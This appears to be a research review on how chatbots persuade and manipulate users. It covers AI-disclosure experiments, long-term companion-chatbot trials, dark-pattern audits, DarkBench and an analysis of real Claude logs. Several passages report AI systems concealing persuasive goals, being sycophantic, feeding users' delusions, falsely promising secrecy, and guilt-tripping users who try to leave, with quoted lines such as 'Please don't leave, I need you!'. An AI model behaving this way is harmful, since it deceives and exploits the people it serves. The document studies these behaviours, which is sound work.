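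A label may also do nothing simply because people already know they are talking to a machine. Customers in Luo and colleagues' experiment could easily think that a person had called them, so disclosure gave them new information. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew they were chatting with an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label even remembered seeing one. Their result shows that a label adds little to what people have already worked out, but not that disclosure would have no effect on people who believe they are talking to a person.

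### Knowing what the machine is trying to do

Ana can know that Sophie is a chatbot and still not know that the retailer has instructed it to sell the $900 machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of knowledge in one experiment. They randomly assigned 1,500 people to three groups. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with the same LLM, which used facts to argue for the policy and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

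One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. The third group saw the same AI label, and the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the order to conceal its goal.

| What participants saw | Average change in support for the policy |
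|---|---|
| No disclosure | +12.6 points |
| AI label | +13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | +6.3 points |

The AI label made no detectable difference to persuasion, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the instructions cut the persuasive effect roughly in half. People who had read them thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties for it. A company therefore has little reason to reveal its instructions voluntarily, but it loses almost no persuasive power by adding the AI label that European law now requires.

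These results support the persuasion knowledge model but seem to conflict with Costello and colleagues' finding that a warning did not detectably weaken an LLM's effect on conspiracy beliefs. However, that warning revealed only the LLM's goal, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also revealed its method and its orders to hide the goal. All three of their groups already knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, and knowing this did not stop the LLM from moving opinions by about 13 points. Perhaps learning the specific method put people on their guard, or perhaps learning about the concealment made the chatbot seem dishonest. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because everyone in the third group saw all the instructions together.

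A chatbot can also be less persuasive when people suspect it of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which some people were led to see an LLM as politically biased. They found it less persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations with the stronger of two treatments. Their trust in AI chatbots in general also fell, though only by 0.1 standard deviations, so one chatbot's reputation may affect how people treat other chatbots.

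On current evidence, knowing what a chatbot is trying to do, and how, protects people from its arguments more than knowing that it is a machine. The protection is incomplete, since the views of participants who had read the instructions still moved by 6 points. Like the effect of other warnings, it may also fade with repetition. It also depends on the notice being honest. If the retailer discloses that Sophie "helps you find the right machine" and leaves out the instruction about the $900 model, Ana learns Sophie's stated purpose but nothing that would put her on her guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

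## Studies of users over weeks and months

Most of the experiments so far gave people a few minutes with a chatbot, about as long as Ana spends with the retailer's. But many people talk to the same chatbot every day. Over a year they might grow attached to it, tire of it, or tell it things they have told nobody else, and researchers cannot tell from a single session which of these will happen.

People drop out of longer studies, which can distort the results. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot and rate it 60 out of 100 on average. If the 40 who like it least leave, and their average rating was 45, the remaining 60 people's average is 70, although nobody has changed their mind. A control group solves this problem only if the same kinds of people drop out of it.

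### An estate agent and an exercise adviser

Human estate agents often chat about the weather before they ask how much money a client has. *Relational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2001) tested whether software could win trust in the same way. Its agent, Rea, was a life-sized animated character that interviewed people about their housing needs and showed them two virtual flats. A hidden person controlled Rea, following a script. One version asked only about the flat. The other also complained about its microphone and remarked on Boston's prices before it asked what the person could afford.

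Small talk raised extroverts' trust to about the level that introverts felt without it, and had essentially no effect on introverts. It did not make people offer significantly more for the second flat, which cost 50% more than they had said they could pay. The study had only 18 participants, or four or five for each combination of personality and version. The difference between introverts and extroverts may therefore be chance, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on people's offers.

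Researchers at MIT then built Laura, an animated exercise adviser, and studied it for a month. Adults who wanted to be more active talked to Laura at home for about ten minutes a day, choosing their replies from menus. One version chatted, joked, sympathised and referred back to earlier conversations. The other gave the same exercise advice without any of this, and a control group had no adviser but kept the same records and read the same material. The researchers randomly assigned 101 people to the three groups. Of these, 89 finished the month and 84 answered a survey two weeks later, with dropouts spread evenly across the groups.

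People liked the sociable version of Laura more than the plain one, rating it 5.2 out of 7 against 4.6. Near the end of the month, they also reported a slightly stronger bond with it (4.6 against 4.3), on a measure that includes trust. In the last session, they could choose between "Bye" and "Take care Laura, I'll miss you". Of those with the sociable version, 69% chose the warmer farewell, compared with 35% of the others.

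People who used the sociable version did not exercise more, however. At the end of the month, people with either version reached 30 minutes of activity on about 6.2 days a week, and pedometers showed no advantage for the sociable one. Once the sessions stopped, activity fell in all three groups, and 63% of participants returned to their original level or below it.

Among the 45 or so least active participants, those who talked with either version of Laura reached the goal on 5.7 days a week, compared with 3.4 in the control group. The researchers chose this subgroup only after the study had begun, so the result is tentative. It suggests that a daily conversation about exercise may help inactive people, whether or not the adviser is friendly. Most participants eventually found the conversations repetitive, and a few said this reduced their motivation. Conversations with an LLM would take much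 longer to become repetitive.

The sociable version of Laura would have looked like a success if the researchers had asked only how much people liked her. *Do Persuasive Technologies Persuade?* (Hamari, Koivisto and Pakkanen, 2014) reviewed 95 studies of persuasive technology, covering their methods and both their psychological and behavioural results. Evidence on behaviour is scarcer for agents like Laura. *Embodied Conversational Agents Providing Motivational Interviewing to Improve Health-Related Behaviors* (Mercado, Espinosa-Curiel and Martínez-Miranda, 2023) found 14 studies of animated health advisers that used a counselling method meant to draw out people's own reasons for changing. Eight assessed whether people found the adviser acceptable, usable or pleasant, but only four tested changes in behaviour with a randomised trial.

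### Whether closeness grows

Bickmore and Cassell drew on social penetration theory, which holds that relationships deepen as people exchange increasingly personal information. A chatbot with a memory could take part in such an exchange. If Ana mentions that her baby sleeps badly and the chatbot asks about it a week later, she may take this as concern and tell it more. Its advice can then fit her circumstances better, which gives her another reason to trust it. But if novelty explains why the politeness experiment failed, closeness should fade instead.

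A study at Tilburg University suggests that a chatbot's appeal fades as its novelty wears off. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people, mostly students, talk to Mitsuku, a prize-winning social chatbot, seven times over three weeks. After each conversation, participants answered questions, including about intimacy, empathy and how much they liked the chatbot. Their sense of closeness declined over the seven conversations. Mitsuku was not an LLM, though, so people may have tired of its limitations rather than of talking to a machine.

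In interviews, by contrast, people who chose their own chatbot have described forming a relationship with it. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 users of Replika, a companion app, for 12 weeks. Their relationships formed gradually, mostly as social penetration theory predicts, although some users began to confide sooner than others. Other interviews with Replika users suggest that people may talk to it less often once the relationship settles but still value it, so declining use does not necessarily mean declining attachment.

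The two results are compatible because the students talked to Mitsuku for a study, while the Replika users had sought out a companion. People who found Replika dull would probably have deleted it before anyone could interview them over 12 weeks. To learn how a chatbot affects people in general, researchers have to randomly assign people to use it.

### Loneliness after a week and after a month

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness (2024)* reports an experiment in which people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness fell after each session, and on four of the seven days it was significantly lower than in a control group. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because a daily check-in from researchers felt caring. The analysis left out everyone who missed a day, and people the chatbot did not help may have been more likely to miss one.

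People can feel less lonely just after a conversation without becoming less lonely over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)* compared chatbot users with a control group over time and found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Other results are mixed. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)* describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot gained in wellbeing compared with students without it. It also describes an experiment in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned fellow participant. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

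*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study of a general-purpose chatbot by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked people in the United States to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study.

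Participants became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays.

Comparisons between the groups are more informative, but the differences were tiny. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale. Voice users also scored 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, which measured how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. People given personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

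Even these small differences are uncertain, because the assigned chatbot affected how long people talked. Users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for users of text. When researchers compare only people with equal usage, they may be comparing different kinds of people, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

The results still count against the idea that a more human-like chatbot necessarily makes people more dependent on it. Text users also disclosed more about themselves than voice users did, which fits Gulati and Oliver's argument that people confide more readily in writing. Fang and colleagues suggest a simpler reason: typing is more private when other people are nearby.

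Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it at the end of the month. They measured trust only then, so trust may have encouraged dependence, or people may have come to trust a chatbot they already felt they needed.

### Liking and attachment

An LLM's friendliness may affect users differently in the first week than in the fourth. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by varying how strongly an LLM sought a relationship with its user. At its most relationship-seeking, the LLM joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while at its least it was cold and formal.

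The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was by changing the model's internal calculations instead of its written instructions. In simplified form, h′ = h + λv, where h is the model's internal representation of the conversation, v is a direction in that representation that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and λ ranges from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). Users could not easily override this setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

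Kirk and colleagues signed up 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session, 1,820 (91%) reached the last one, and dropout did not differ between groups. Low dropout makes these results more secure than those of the ChatGPT trial.

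The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (λ above zero) with people who used a relationship-avoiding model (λ below zero). All ratings were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average advantage of relationship-seeking models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference | No detectable change |
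| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |

People therefore enjoyed the friendly models less as the weeks passed but were sadder to part from them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can keep wanting something they like less and less. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. Their attachment may have formed earlier and become visible only then. The difference in how fast sadness rose was also barely significant.

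Participants' behavior at the end also supports attachment, though less clearly. After the last session, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month. People also said goodbye no more often overall to relationship-seeking models, because many said goodbye to the coldest version too. The sociable Laura had nearly doubled the rate of warm farewells, but Laura's users were choosing only between two ways to leave.

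Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness (λ = 0.5) and was lower at the maximum. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, and models had become more relationship-seeking since 2023. A company that keeps the version users prefer after one conversation will choose a friendly model, although much of that preference wears off within a month.

Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, which included loneliness. People felt slightly better just after talking to one, but this benefit shrank too. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional conversations took the place of something more useful, rather than harming people.

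To look for dependence, the researchers checked whether each person's liking and sadness at parting had risen or fallen. Liking fell while sadness rose in 23% of participants. That share is weak evidence of dependence by itself, since random changes would put about a quarter of people in each of the four combinations of rising and falling. The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence. Relationship-seeking models produced this pattern in one more person out of every 23 than relationship-avoiding models did, and in one more out of every 11 when the topics were also emotional.

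In separate tests, the model also became much more sycophantic as the friendliness setting increased. Some of the users' attachment may therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with them, not from its jokes or apparent feelings. A further trial could hold agreement constant and vary only the friendliness.

These results only partly support the prediction that social cues keep their effect as people get used to them. The extra enjoyment mostly wore off within 20 sessions, as the novelty account predicts, but the extra attachment did not. People who had used a relationship-seeking model for a month were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no such effect a month later.

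### Whether memory builds trust

If trust grows because a chatbot remembers what people confide, taking away its memory should slow that growth. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the model with a memory received summaries of all earlier conversations and instructions to use them. Participants rated how well it remembered them at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the model without a memory.

Giving the model a memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, or on their emotional and social health. Memory did improve a few measures of the relationship, such as how much the model seemed like a friend rather than a tool, which rose by 3 points out of 100. Relationship-seeking behaviour shifted the same rating by 14 points and made models without a memory seem 13 points better at remembering the user. Like ELIZA's users, people apparently credited a chatbot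 with abilities it lacked when its replies sounded attentive.

The topic of conversation mattered more. After one week, people assigned to emotional topics scored about 7 points higher for reliance than those assigned to politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. The reliance score combined acting on the model's advice or information with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4 points to 9. Repeated personal conversation can thus increase reliance, and this seems to happen even when the chatbot's memory is not accurate.

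Results over a year give the disclosure theory little more support. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who confided more at the start confided somewhat more a year later, but they did not use the chatbot more intensively or more for companionship. Those for whom it was already a larger part of daily life later confided more and used it more for companionship. Habitual use may therefore encourage disclosure more than the reverse.

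Neither result settles whether memory makes people trust a chatbot more. Kirk and colleagues measured helpfulness and reliance, but not trust itself. Four weeks may also be too short for a shared history to matter. A chatbot that remembers a year of Ana's purchases could earn her trust by giving better advice, which is harder in a policy debate. Researchers could test this by giving people tasks where a chatbot's memory of them improves its advice, then comparing trust with and without memory after several months.

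### Heavy use as a cause or a sign of need

Heavy users tend to do worse than light users. In the ChatGPT trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, dependence was 0.10 points higher and loneliness 0.03 points higher. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, so the pattern is not just due to lonely people using the chatbot more from the beginning. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect.

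Surveys at a single point in time are even harder to interpret. *Chatbot Companionship (2024)* found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness among active users of companion chatbots. People who used the chatbots more had smaller social networks, but they may have neglected their friends for the chatbot or turned to it because they had few friends.

The year-long Character.AI study followed the same people. Of the 439 who answered again, 331 were still using chatbots, and among those 331 the number who described companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who kept up heavy social use had lower wellbeing. Using a statistical model, Zhang and colleagues attributed this mainly to spending less time with other people in person. The indirect link between early use and later wellbeing was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

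Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and wellbeing, so the study cannot show whether chatbots replaced time with friends or made up for a lack of it. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, so the results may not describe those who lost interest in chatbots or developed serious problems with them.

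People's reasons for using a chatbot may be a better warning sign of problematic use than the time they spend on it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, went back to participants in a five-week experiment from 2024. In that experiment, 89 people discussed personal and emotional matters with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, and 60 used AI as they normally would. Attachment rose in the first group, but self-reported dependence did not measurably increase in either.

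A year later, 114 of the 149 answered questions about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. Problematic use was higher among people who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help. Using AI to manage feelings and difficulties accounted for more of this link than how often people used it. This was also true for practical motives, so people who start using AI for practical tasks may be at greater risk if they begin talking to it about their worries.

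Suh and colleagues first measured problematic use at the one-year follow-up, so they cannot show that it had increased. Their measure also counts using a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use. This overlaps with using a chatbot to manage feelings, so some of the connection between managing feelings this way and problematic use comes from the questions themselves.

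Users' existing need for social connection probably explains some of the differences between them. In the randomised companion study, people with a stronger desire for social connection saw the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Heavy use could still cause harm, since a lonely person may turn to a chatbot for comfort and then see friends even less. Researchers could test this by asking a randomly chosen group of heavy users to halve their time with the chatbot for several months. If heavy use makes people lonely, that group should become less lonely than the other heavy users. Cutting down should not help if heavy use is only a sign of need, and some people might feel worse without the company.

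## Audits of websites, apps and chatbots in use

The experiments so far measured the effects of tricks that researchers chose, but not how often people meet such tricks in the products they use. To measure that, auditors visit websites, open apps or question chatbots, and count the tricks they find. Their totals depend heavily on how they search and what they count as a trick.

### Counting patterns on websites and in apps

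Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, to collect text from shopping websites. They selected the English-language shops from a list of the world's most popular websites, and the crawler found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 sites. On each page it chose options such as size and colour, put the product in the basket and tried to reach the checkout, saving about 13 million pieces of text overall. The researchers removed duplicates, used a program to group similar wordings into 10,277 clusters, and looked through the clusters for deceptive patterns.

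The audit found 1,818 examples of deceptive patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the sites examined. Low-stock messages were the most common (632), followed by countdown timers (393) and messages about what other customers were doing (313). Only seven sites slipped extra products into the basket. Popular sites were more likely than obscure ones to use deceptive patterns.

A countdown timer is honest if the offer ends when it reaches zero. To check messages that changed over time, the crawler revisited the sites every four hours for five days. In all, the researchers identified 234 deceptive examples on 183 sites. *Dark Patterns Past Present and Future* (Narayanan, 2020) reports 140 shopping sites with deceptive timers and shows one from the online shop JustFab, where the offer continued after the timer ran out.

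The 11.1% figure is a minimum. The crawler read only text, so it could not detect a "decline" button in pale grey. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on only 66, so it could easily miss charges that appear at the last step, of which it found five examples.

In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (2020), Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues manually audited 240 popular free Android apps, 30 from each of eight categories. They used each app for ten minutes while recording the screen. They created accounts, opened the settings and shopped up to the point of payment. Two researchers then reviewed the recordings together, because the team had found that even experts overlooked patterns they were used to seeing.

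Of the 240 apps, 95% contained at least one deceptive pattern, with an average of 7.4 per app. Pop-ups interrupted users in 55% of the apps, while 61% made the option that suited the company more prominent and 60% preselected such options.

The studies measured different things, so their results don't show that apps are almost nine times as likely as shops to deceive people. Di Geronimo and colleagues counted any design that seemed to benefit the app rather than the user, including requests to rate the app and advertisements that unlock a feature. A person using an app also notices much that a text crawler misses. Totals vary among app studies too. *Linguistic Dead-Ends and Alphabet Soup* (Hidaka, Kobuki and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 3.9 patterns per app in 200 popular Japanese apps. The difference could come from the apps or from the counting rules.

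### Why a crawler misses a slanted answer

A countdown timer is easy to audit because it uses much the same words on every site and anyone can check its claim by waiting. It is harder to audit Ana's chatbot when it mentions that some owners find the $600 machine noisy. The remark appears only if a customer asks, and in different words each time, so a program that groups similar wordings has little to group. The remark may also be accurate, so an auditor has to know what a fair answer would contain to recognise the slant.

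An auditor could ask the chatbot to compare the two machines several hundred times, count the warnings about each, and compare them with the results of independent noise tests. But the slant might appear only when the customer mentions a baby or says that money is no problem, so the auditor has to decide whom to impersonate as well as what to ask. Researchers have tried writing prompts intended to provoke bad behaviour, simulating ordinary conversations, and analysing real ones.

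### DarkBench

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts, with an LLM's help, to test for six kinds of behaviour:

- **Brand bias:** favouring the products of the company that made the model.
- **User retention:** fostering a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is.
- **Sycophancy:** being even slightly untruthful to reinforce what the user believes.
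- **Anthropomorphisation:** giving the impression of being a person.
- **Harmful generation:** producing dangerous or misleading content on request.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text when asked only to rephrase or summarise it.

Fourteen models from five companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, each replied once to every prompt. Three LLMs judged all 9,240 replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the behaviour appeared in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. Sneaking was the most common (79%), followed by user retention (77%), and sycophancy was the least common (13%).

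The choice of judge made a large difference. The overall average was 43% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found sneaking in 49% of replies, compared with 79% for GPT-4o. Three people also labelled 1,680 replies, and GPT-4o agreed with them on sneaking 72% of the time. It caught nearly every case they had marked, so most of the disagreements were over replies that only GPT-4o considered sneaky, and the 79% is probably too high. Comparisons between models are more reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate with all three judges, so its low rate was not only a result of judging its own replies.

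Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench as evidence that such behaviour is common in chatbots, but the benchmark cannot support that claim because its prompts were written to provoke the behaviour. In one prompt, the user has had a rough day, has nobody to talk to and could "really use a friend". A reply that accepts the role is likely to count as user retention. Harmful generation also fits poorly among the benchmark's categories, because a user who asks for an essay in favour of starvation diets and gets one has received something dangerous but has not been tricked.

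Kran and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. They tested them without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, so they could not have detected a retailer telling its chatbot to favour the $900 machine.

### Persuasion in everyday advice

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) examined how chatbots behave when they haven't been told to persuade. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions. An LLM then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, replied. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations, including some in which the models were told to persuade, for comparison.

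Without those instructions, 7,654 of the 7,657 model replies analysed contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts. But the techniques counted included logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, and a useful chatbot must sometimes give reasons for its advice. We can therefore infer almost nothing about manipulation from the models' near-100% rate.

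People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony than the models did, and sometimes used time pressure or threats, which were rare or absent in the models' replies. The models gave reasons and evidence, except in conversations about mental health, where they turned to encouragement (53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall). Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that this reliance on information may explain why people see LLMs as impartial. If so, an auditor who searches only for pressure and threats will miss most of a chatbot's influence, because a one-sided selection of good reasons looks like any other helpful answer.

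### Saying goodbye to a companion

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, whereas they would just close a website. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations. The company can tell from a farewell that it is about to lose the user's attention, and the chatbot has a chance to reply.

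To see how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two people classified them. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

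The study's reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it would lower the average to 31%. A program played the user in conversations with the real apps, although the abstract refers to "real farewells".

Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something worth staying for (16%). In 13%, the chatbot wrote as though the user could not leave without its permission, sometimes describing physical restraint.

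De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one modelled on the apps' replies. They could then end the conversation at any time.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
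| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?", followed by a complaint that they had only just met | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

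All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but by no more than a minute and a half on average. Curiosity explained much of the last tactic's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages in every group, since people wrote back to complain. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. One participant offered to come back after eight in the evening. Some people were therefore still polite to chatbots, although politeness to computers may have disappeared from the desktop experiment.

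In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more likely to abandon the app and speak badly of it. Needy or coercive language had the worst effects. This supports the prediction that heavy-handed tactics reduce trust. The hint about one more thing kept people longest, yet it provoked negative reactions in only 4% of the conversations that the researchers read, compared with 33% for grabbing the user's arm. A company might therefore gain most from a tactic that few people resent.

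### Logs of real conversations

Finding out what a chatbot has done, rather than what it might do with simulated users, requires conversation logs, which companies rarely let outsiders read. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had access because several of them work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and gave the researchers summaries.

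Researchers rated each conversation, from none to severe, for the risk that it would leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

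The risk varied greatly with the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three problems. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. In some cases the chatbot repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others it wrote romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait, and the user seemed to send them unchanged.

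False beliefs arose less from invented facts than from sycophancy, as the chatbot agreed with what users already suspected. In DarkBench, by contrast, sycophancy was the rarest behaviour. Each DarkBench test covered only one reply to a dubious claim, such as that the Earth is flat. In most of the groups of risky conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, the problem grew as the conversation went on, which a test with one exchange cannot detect.

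Most of these figures measure risk rather than actual harm. The researchers found signs that a user had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that the user regretted or that went against their values in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

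Very rare events are hard to count accurately. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. If it rated just one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe would be mistakes.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had turned delusional. The chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas 37.5% of the time, and claimed that other people admired the user 3.6% of the time. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The study chose people for whom things had gone wrong, so its percentages do not apply to users in general. Together, the two studies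 suggest that extreme flattery is rare overall but constant in a few conversations, so an auditor who samples a few hundred ordinary chats would probably find none.

### Which interface patterns have a chat form

In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), which lists 37 patterns that auditors might look for. Joshi and colleagues collected hundreds of patterns from earlier research on websites, games and robots, and kept those that could apply to chatbots. They grouped them into five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading people with information, prolonging use, creating a false social connection, and pressing people to pay.

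The list shows which practices are possible but doesn't measure how common they are. Some entries have no known example, such as making users pay to keep a chatbot's memories of them. Others are broad. When asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the room. Joshi and colleagues classify this as a way of extracting personal data, although it is hard to recommend a sofa without knowing whether it will fit.

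DarkBench includes a similar comparison that shows which of Brignull's patterns the benchmark covers. The table below draws on both comparisons and on the audits above.

| Pattern | On websites and in apps | Does it have a chat form? | Observed in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A greeting card that appears in the basket with a bouquet | Yes, but it changes words instead of purchases | Models altered the opinion in a sentence when asked only to rephrase it (Kran and colleagues) |
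| Nagging | Repeated pop-ups asking for a rating | Yes | ChatGPT ended an answer with a teaser, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is" (Joshi and colleagues) |
| Obstruction | An account that is easy to open and hard to delete | Partly; words can delay people, but only the interface can stop them | Companion apps wrote as if the user could not leave without permission (De Freitas and colleagues) |
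| False urgency | A countdown to an offer that never ends | Possible, but these audits found no clear case | The closest is ChatGPT's count of the messages left on its better model, which may be accurate (Joshi and colleagues) |
| Shaming | "No, I don't want Free Shipping" | Yes | Companion apps implied that leaving would hurt them (De Freitas and colleagues) |
| Hidden advertising | Sponsored items that look like ordinary content | Yes, though payment is hard to prove | Asked for the best chatbot, Meta's Llama 3 described Llama (Kran and colleagues) |
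| Relationship-based patterns | Little equivalent | Yes, and they depend on conversation | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret: "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul" (Joshi and colleagues) |

Relationship-based patterns need their own row because they work through the user's sense of a bond with the chatbot. One example is Meta AI's promise, which is false because Meta keeps the conversation and its staff or contractors may read it. A privacy policy could contain the same falsehood, but few people would confide in a document as they might in a chatbot. Replika similarly advertises "a companion that truly cares". Some of these techniques are older than chatbots. Researchers had already described robots designed to be cute and games in which characters plead with the player, but neither could ask about the user's day and tailor the plea to the answer.

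The row on shaming contradicts one of the reasons Kran and colleagues left shaming out of DarkBench, which was their view that chatbots rarely use emotional manipulation of that kind. In the goodbye study, replies implying that the user was hurting the chatbot made up 21% of the manipulative ones, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps that used such tactics. Like Amazon's button, "Please don't leave, I need you!" attaches a bad feeling to the choice that the company doesn't want. It goes further than the button, which could only make customers feel foolish, because the chatbot presents itself as a victim.

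The disagreement comes mainly from what each team tested. DarkBench has no category of prompts in which the user declines an offer or tries to leave, so it included few situations where shaming was likely. It also tested general-purpose models without a company's instructions, not companion apps that earn more when people stay. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that shaming may be common in chatbots built to sell subscriptions. Their view may well hold for plain assistants, but it does not hold for companion apps as a group, although Flourish shows that a companion app can do without shaming.

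### Advertising in chatbots

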